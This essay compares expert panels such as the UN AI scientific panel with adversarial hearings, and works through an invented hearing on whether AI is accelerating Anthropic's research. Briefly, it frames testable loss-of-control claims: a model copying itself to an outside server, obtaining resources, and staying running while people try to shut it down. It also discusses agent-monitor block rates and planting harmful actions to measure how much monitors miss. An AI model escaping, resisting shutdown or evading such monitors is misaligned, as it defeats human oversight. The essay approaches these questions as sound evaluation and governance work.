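On 21 September, a reporter asked members of the UN panel about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Straits Times reported their answers. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of everything or unimportant, and said the truth is more nuanced. Bengio wanted a rational discussion that included the uncertainty and severity of the risks. He warned that anyone who shouts about the danger can expect others to shout just as loudly.

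In July, the co-chairs had sounded more alarmed. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* quotes Ressa as saying the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. This does not amount to an open split, since a person can think the danger is serious and still dislike apocalyptic language.

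Nobody outside the panel can tell whether Barral and Bengio differ only in tone or also in how likely they think a catastrophe is. Barral's employer develops AI, and Bengio has warned about AI's dangers for years. In a hearing, an opponent would bring up both facts and ask each of them to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### What deliberation does well

A panel can address many more questions than a hearing. The 2026 Safety Report has 16 sections, on subjects from cyberattacks to labour markets, and took about a year. A hearing would probably need several months for a single disputed claim. Most of what officials need to know about AI is not in serious dispute, so appointing advocates to argue over it would be wasteful.

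A standing panel can also learn from its mistakes and improve its later reports, which a court that meets for one case cannot do. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, asked for an outside review after journalists found errors in its 2007 report, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. It then changed how it prepares reports, expresses uncertainty and corrects errors.

Governments more readily accept findings from experts they helped to choose. Experts writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued from the experience of climate change that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action. According to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the advisers whom governments nominate promote the findings in their own countries. Canada's is its chief science adviser, who presumably has easy access to the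 government. However, the 2026 edition's list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

Members can also combine what they know. In a 1998 experiment, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle. About 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with about three-quarters of the groups that discussed it. Once one member works out a puzzle like this, the others can see that the solution is right. Panel members can often settle whether a study measured what its authors claim in the same way, but no member can show the others the correct probability of an AI takeover.

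### What groups do to disagreement

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone almost never got this wrong. When everyone else in the room, all secretly working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer aloud, the students went along with them about 37% of the time. If one other person gave the right answer, the students went along only about a quarter as often.

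Experts on real panels seem to conform somewhat as students did in experiments on judging lines, even though experts are judging evidence and have reputations for independence to protect. The FDA's advisory committees voted aloud, one member after another, until the agency moved to simultaneous voting in 2007. Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord later found signs in the old voting records that members had sometimes followed earlier voters instead of their own judgment. The order of speaking probably also matters on a panel co-chaired by one of the world's most famous computer scientists.

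Groups also tend to discuss what everybody already knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985, when they asked groups of four to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the facts in his favour among the members, only 18% did. This is a serious problem for a panel of 40 people from different disciplines, because it has so many members in order to use their specialised knowledge.

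When members lean the same way at the start, discussion can push them further in that direction. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate policy and two other issues in groups from their own city. The liberals became more liberal, the conservatives more conservative, and members of each group more alike, even in the opinions they gave anonymously afterwards. The UN panel's diversity protects it somewhat, but its members differ visibly by region and gender, while nobody has published their opinions about AI danger.

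Agreement within a panel is weaker evidence than it seems. In a 2017 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had several mock panels of experienced reviewers score the same medical grant applications. Discussion brought the scores within each panel closer together but moved the panels' scores further apart from one another. An official who saw only one panel would not have known that other panels scored the same applications differently.

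Even when a panel agrees, its members may agree only on the wording. In 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour. Experts who agreed on the word "plausible" in the Safety Report could differ just as widely on what it means.

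A panel can also agree by leaving out the difficult part. In its 2007 report, the climate panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The figures excluded faster flow from the ice sheets, because scientists did not yet know how to model it. The report stated this openly, but readers could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. The 2013 report allowed for this flow and put the upper end at 82 centimetres for roughly the same period. With AI, experts find it hardest to agree on the questions that worry people most.

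### Panel and hearing compared

| Yardstick | Expert panel | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good when members can show one another the answer; a mistake they share may go unnoticed | Good when advocates know things the judges do not; a skilled advocate can mislead |
| Narrowing of disagreement | Happens in private | Anyone can compare the lists of disputed claims before and after |
| Perceived fairness | Balanced membership, but the losers can't check that anyone put their case | Each side chooses its advocate, though a fringe view may get equal time |
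| Use by decision-makers | Governments expect the report and discuss it on a fixed date | Depends on an official promising to respond |
| Cost and time | Four months to a year for many subjects | Months for one claim |

Panels clearly get more use than hearings and cost less per subject. Hearings are better at visibly narrowing disagreements and are probably fairer to the losing side, although the public may still trust 40 scientists more than two advocates. Which is more accurate depends on the question. In the debate experiments, opposing advocates seemed to help lay judges only when the expert adviser was right less than about 70% of the time. Panels are probably right far more often than that about what today's AI systems can do, but nobody knows how often they are right about future developments.

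This suggests using a panel for most of a report and adversarial methods for the few paragraphs where its members disagree most. To find those paragraphs, the organisers should ask every member anonymously, before and after any discussion, how likely each main claim is to be true, and publish both sets of answers. Readers who see that 40 members' estimates for a claim range from 2% to 70% will not take the word "plausible" to mean that the panel agreed.

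### Signed dissents

The simplest addition is a signed dissent, printed next to the passage it disputes. The Safety Report's rules already allow dissenting views, and Asch's results suggest that one open dissenter makes it easier for others to speak. The dissenter should identify the claim, give the evidence against it and explain what would change their mind. The majority should answer in the same place.

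Newspapers may report one dissenter out of 40 as "scientists split", so the panel should print the number of members on each side with the dissent. Some members will hesitate to sign a dissent for fear of annoying a government or an employer. The anonymous estimates would at least show that these dissenters exist.

A panel could also publish earlier drafts. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a submission from Oxford, proposed that the UN panel's working groups release preliminary drafts as soon as they had approved them. Readers could then compare a group's draft with the final version and see what the full panel had softened.

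### A critic for each chapter

The panel could also appoint one critic for each section, who would see drafts early and publish a short list of objections with the writers' replies. With six objections to each of the Safety Report's 16 sections, the writers would have to write 96 replies, far fewer than climate scientists write for one of their reports. The critic should be someone who actually disagrees with the section, since an assigned devil's advocate seems to stimulate less thought. Kapoor or Narayanan would be a natural choice for a section on loss of control that Christiano had helped to write, and Christiano would be a natural choice for a section that either of them had helped to write.

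This arrangement could make the other members less critical, because they could leave criticism to the appointed critic. The critic might also become as easy to ignore as a permanent dissent office. Appointing a new critic for each edition would help, as would requiring the chair to approve each reply by name.

### A hearing on one paragraph

For the most disputed claim, the panel could hold a small science court and take the finding back into its own text. One candidate is the sentence that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. As it stands, the sentence is too vague for judges, but two advocates and a referee could divide it into narrower claims, for example:

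- A current model can copy itself to an outside server without human help.
- It can obtain the money or computing power to keep running there.
- It can keep running for 30 days while people who know about it try to shut it down.

The advocates would exchange written evidence, and three judges from outside the panel would rule on whatever remained in dispute. If the judges found the first claim true under test conditions, could not reach a finding on the second, and found the third false, the panel could replace its sentence with one that reports all three results. LeCun and Christiano could both learn something from the new sentence, which they probably can't from the present one.

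The panel should keep control of its report, so the judges' finding would be advisory. But if the members reject the finding, they should publish their reasons point by point, as the FDA's commissioner did when he overruled the aspartame board. Otherwise, the panel could drop a finding it disliked without explanation.

The UN panel could try this under its existing powers, which let it set up working groups, consult outside experts and publish briefs between annual reports. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page, the panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. A hearing early that year could produce a brief in time if the companies supplied the models and records the judges needed.

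The members' anonymous estimates should decide which paragraph goes to the judges. If the members chose it themselves, they might pick one that could not embarrass any of them.

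## A worked example: is AI already speeding up AI research?

Christiano and LeCun disagree partly about how fast AI has progressed so far. AI companies already use their own models for much of their research and keep records of the results, so advocates would have those records to argue over as well as forecasts.

The hearing in this example is invented, including its sponsorship, rules, timetable and budget, but the evidence comes from published sources. The sponsor is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which wants to know whether AI already lets Anthropic make two years of progress in one. As Rodriguez explains, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything inside its AI development by the time it reaches that threshold. The example assumes that Anthropic supplies its records and keeps those protections in place during the hearing. If Anthropic declared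 that it had reached the threshold, the Trust could cancel the hearing.

### Wording the claim

"AI is speeding up AI research" is too weak to argue about, because a 1% improvement would make it true. A better draft is "By 31 October 2026, AI had at least doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic for a sustained period." This specifies a developer, a date and a size. The referee would still send it back, because it doesn't define "pace", "sustained" or the earlier period used for comparison.

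Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold with two conditions, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, capabilities must be improving, or the company must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the doubling must be "plausibly attributable" to AI automating research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

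The draft claim is harder to satisfy than that second condition. In its November study of the company, METR estimated that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the old pace is 1, the increase is 0.9 and AI's share of it is about 0.7, so the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. That means AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. With the same 80% share, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one for AI to have doubled the pace of progress. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold, and she could be right even if the draft claim is false.

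The referee would split the draft into three statements, using AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score:

- Pace: from November 2025 to October 2026, Anthropic's highest AECI score rose at least twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025.
- Duration: in each half of that year, it rose at least 1.5 times as fast as in the earlier period.
- Cause: with the same staff and computing power but no help from AI, it would have risen at most half as fast as it did.

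A model counts from the day its training ends, whether or not Anthropic releases it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October. Leaving them out would end the record at the point most in dispute.

### Facts that both sides could accept

Most of the widely quoted figures belong on the list of accepted facts, because they are probably accurate and none of them establishes a doubling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Faster coding also doesn't speed up the rest of the work. If writing code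 takes 40% of the time on a project and AI makes it eight times faster, the project still takes 65% as long as before. At Anthropic, the new bottleneck is human code review.

Anthropic's index of research automation addresses the question more directly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The referee could have people re-rate 200 randomly chosen records without seeing the original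 ratings. If the true share is 26%, their figure will probably fall within six percentage points of it.

In one of Anthropic's tests, models saw a research session up to the point where the researcher took a wrong turn, and another Claude judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model's step was judged better in 64% of 129 such cases in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' steps were judged better only about 20% of the time. Advocates will be tempted to quote only one of these results, so the accepted statement should include both.

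OpenAI's figures concern another company, so they provide only context. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. Its agents put in 3.1 workdays for each human workday, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they replace. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though they had more computing power too.

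### What would remain in dispute

The pace statement depends on the small difference between 1.9 and 2. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the judges treat that as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. On this evidence alone, the statement narrowly fails even the "more likely than not" standard, but this doesn't show that progress has not sped up.

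The figure also depends on the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's two explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Two advocates who each chose their own analysis could therefore reach different but defensible figures, so they should agree on the method before either sees the unreleased scores.

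A sceptic would probably attack the duration statement next, since a single good model can look like a faster trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index usually rises 10 points a year and that a breakthrough adds another 10 points once. The index would rise 20 points that year, double the usual amount, but only 10 the next. Comparing the two halves of the year would reveal the jump, because most of the gain would fall in one half. The unreleased models would also help, since they show what happened after the jump.

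The statement about cause is the hardest. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* quotes METR as confident that a faster rise in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. Outside sceptics can't check either point because of the redactions, but both advocates in the hearing would see the evidence.

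Staff opinion is plentiful but weak evidence. In March 2026, the median of 130 research staff polled by Anthropic thought they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would have without AI. By autumn, The Indian Express reports, users of the strongest internal model estimated about 12 times as much on average. The later estimate came from informal polls and interviews, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

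Exaggeration may not fully explain the gap between 12 and 1.9. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that AI speeds up research work without adding chips or data, so it must more than double that work to double overall progress. Suppose the pace of progress varies with the square root of research effort when computing power stays the same. Fourfold effort would then double the pace, and METR's 1.9 would imply about 3.6 times the effort. Twelvefold effort would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is well above METR's 1.9. So either the staff overestimate their gains or extra effort counts for less than the square-root rule implies.

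At this point the referee's list might look like this:

| Statement | Reply |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026. | Accepted |
| By the company's own rating, Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August 2026. | Accepted, once people have re-rated a sample |
| AECI has risen faster since October 2025 than it did before. | Accepted, because even the lowest estimate is 1.1 |
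| Pace: it rose at least twice as fast. | Challenged: the best estimate is 1.9 |
| Duration: it rose at least 1.5 times as fast in each half of the year. | Challenged: one strong model could explain the rise |
| Cause: without AI it would have risen at most half as fast. | Challenged: nobody has compared similar work with and without AI |

The sceptic should also be free to add a statement about the index itself. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which don't include choosing which problem to work on.

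### The people and the records

The advocate for the claim should be someone who has already argued for it in public. Cotra fits, but she works for METR, whose study supplies most of the evidence. She says she neither worked on the study nor saw the unredacted version. The Trust might prefer to choose someone with no link to METR and call METR's researchers as witnesses. The opposing advocate should be an economist or computer scientist who sincerely doubts that benchmark scores track research progress.

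Anthropic should supply records and witnesses but run neither case, because its interests conflict. Fast progress appeals to investors, but crossing the threshold commits the company to costly protections and invites regulation. OpenAI faces the same conflict. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company published its measurements on the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. That timing makes it hard to dismiss the measurements as advertising.

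Three judges would be enough: a statistician who studies breaks in trends, an economist who measures productivity, and an engineer who has run a large experimental programme outside AI. None should hold shares in an AI company. A lawyer who has arbitrated trade-secret disputes would make a good referee, since much of the work will be deciding who may see which evidence.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found in January 2026 that outside knowledge of research automation depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. METR has since shown that a company can open much more. Its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists what Anthropic let it see, and both advocates would need at least the same:

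| Record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| AECI scores for every model, with the date its training ended | Pace and duration |
| Training compute by area, and headcount | Whether something other than AI caused the rise |
| Measures of progress in each stage of training | Whether gains came from one breakthrough or many small ones |
| The company's past forecasts for its own models | Whether progress beat what insiders expected |
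| Interviews, polls and the records behind the automation index | How staff actually use AI |

Anthropic could still redact the published report, but it could not withhold records from the judges or either advocate. For each finding, the judges would state how much it depends on evidence readers can't see. Everyone with access to the records would have to agree not to trade Anthropic's shares. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic was preparing in November for what could be the largest stock offering ever, and unreleased models' scores could move the share price.

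### Timetable and budget

| Weeks | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The Trust appoints the referee, advocates and judges, and publishes the statements, the standard of proof and the name of the person who will respond to the report |
| 4–9 | Both teams study the records, and Anthropic answers written questions within five working days |
| 10 | Both sides file their evidence on the same day |
| 11–12 | Each side replies, and the referee updates the list |
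| 13 | A two-day hearing covers the statements still in dispute |
| 15 | The judges report |
| 17 | The Trust and Anthropic publish their responses |

Seventeen weeks is fast for a hearing, but Anthropic finished training three models in about that time in 2026. The statements therefore refer to a fixed period, which a new release cannot change.

The budget assumes each person costs $8,000 a week, including overheads. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Each advocate's team gets 36 person-weeks because it must also answer an opponent.

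| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates | Two teams of three people for 12 weeks | $576,000 |
| Judges | Three people for 5 weeks each | $120,000 |
| Referee and administrator | 10 weeks and 16 weeks | $208,000 |
| Secure rooms, travel, transcripts | Lump sum | $100,000 |
| Reserve | 20% of the above | About $200,000 |
| Total | | About $1.2 million |

Anthropic would pay for its own staff's time. The total is large for an academic review but small for the industry. In August, the heaviest-using tenth of researchers at OpenAI each used more than $7,000 of AI output a day at list prices, so the hearing would cost about as much as one of them uses in 170 days.

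### Three possible findings

The Trust has announced that the judges will decide whether each statement is more likely true than not, and that the company loses if they can't tell. Here are drafts of the report's central paragraph for each outcome.

> Our verdict is "shown." The three statements are more likely true than not, and we put the probability of the cause statement at 65%. We do not know whether the pace will rise further, but the scores of the next two models will help answer this if both sides file forecasts for them now.

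> The claim has not been shown. Progress sped up, probably by between 1.3 and 1.9 times, but AI did not double it. This does not mean that AI's effect is small. The company should repeat the measurement every six months, using the method both sides agreed on.

> The question can't be answered yet. The pace of research roughly doubled, but the records fit both a large effect of AI and a moderate one, because the company has no comparable work done without current models. An experiment could show which is right.

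If the outcome is "not shown", an extra indicator that is easy to track would help between measurements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, the share of research spending that goes to capital. If computers and software take a growing share and salaries a shrinking one, that suggests AI is replacing research labour, though it doesn't show how fast research is progressing.

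The experiment in the third draft would randomly assign some projects to use only models from a year earlier, then count the improvements each group gets into the company's main models. If the groups were the same size and produced 40 and 20 improvements, the ratio would be 2, but the 95% interval would run from about 1.2 to 3.4. Narrowing it to between 1.5 and 2.7 would take about 140 and 70 improvements. Anthropic might well refuse to slow down part of its research for a measurement, and staff might quietly use the newer models anyway. The experiment would also measure research work, not the overall pace, so the judges would still need Linch's distinction between the two.

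On the published evidence, "not answerable yet" seems the most likely outcome for the cause statement. The Trust would then leave the protections in place, because it put the burden of proof on the company. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, so it has little ground to complain.

### The probability of catastrophe

The referee rejects a second claim, "The probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 is at least 5%," because neither advocate can name an observation that would show it to be false. The claim looks better than the first list from Syracuse because it has a date, a number and a definition, but even a century in which AI killed no one would be compatible with it.

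Rewording the claim does not solve the problem. A survey could test whether "most AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more", but it would only measure opinion, and a referee who let the original claim through would only be asking three judges to add their own opinions. It is better to ask each advocate why they think the risk is high or low, and to look for testable statements in their reasons.

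One reason is speed, which follows directly from the first hearing. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The matching statement is that Anthropic's highest AECI score will rise at least as fast in the year to October 2027 as in the year before. Another reason is autonomy. CNA reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. The sides could dispute whether, by the end of 2027, a model will have chosen, tested and added a highly significant training improvement to a released system without human direction.

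A third reason concerns whether people would notice AI agents misbehaving. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. These numbers don't show how much the monitors missed. To estimate that, independent specialists could plant 200 harmful actions among the agents' real actions. If the first monitor blocked all 200, the judges could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1.5% of actions of that kind.

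The last candidate concerns whether a pause would work. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59% in a week in the training work OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. One week at one company proves little, but whether restricting a developer's best model mostly moves its computing power elsewhere is a factual question, and anyone planning a slowdown would want the answer.

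Nobody can combine four such answers into a probability of catastrophe, and the judges should refuse to try. But someone who estimates that probability at 1% and someone who estimates it at 40% may each have to give up a reason for their estimate, and an official can respond to weak monitoring without an estimate.

### Signs that the hearing is failing

The referee should check for problems every week, starting with the teams' requests for records, because after week 10 it is usually too late to fix them. If half of a team's requests are still open in week 6, or Anthropic is supplying summaries instead of scores, the Trust should extend the deadline at the company's expense or tell the judges to report which statements they can't decide for that reason.

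A shrinking list of disputed statements shows progress only if the wording stays as precise as it was. If "at least twice as fast" has become "substantially faster", the sides have not resolved their disagreement. They can also spend too long arguing over an exact threshold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private August report, and that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The referee should ask the Trust whether it would decide differently at 1.97 and at 2.03 and, if not, have the judges report a range.

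Other signs are about behaviour:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Filings discuss Anthropic's share sale, or METR's donors and free AI use, more than the scores | Strike the passages and point to the declarations of interest |
| Replies get longer but answer fewer of the numbered points | Return them, with a word limit for each point |
| Employees who had agreed to an interview withdraw | Ask them privately why, and report the number who withdrew |
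| No judge's estimate has moved by week 12 | Ask each judge which evidence would move it, and whether the records contain any |
| One side briefs journalists before the other has replied | Publish both filings at once |

The most serious sign would be the Trust announcing its decision in week 9, or Anthropic dropping the protections it agreed to keep in place. Either would leave the hearing without a purpose, and sincere advocates would leave. The rules should therefore let the referee stop the hearing without anyone's permission. The list of accepted facts would still be worth publishing, along with the reason for stopping.
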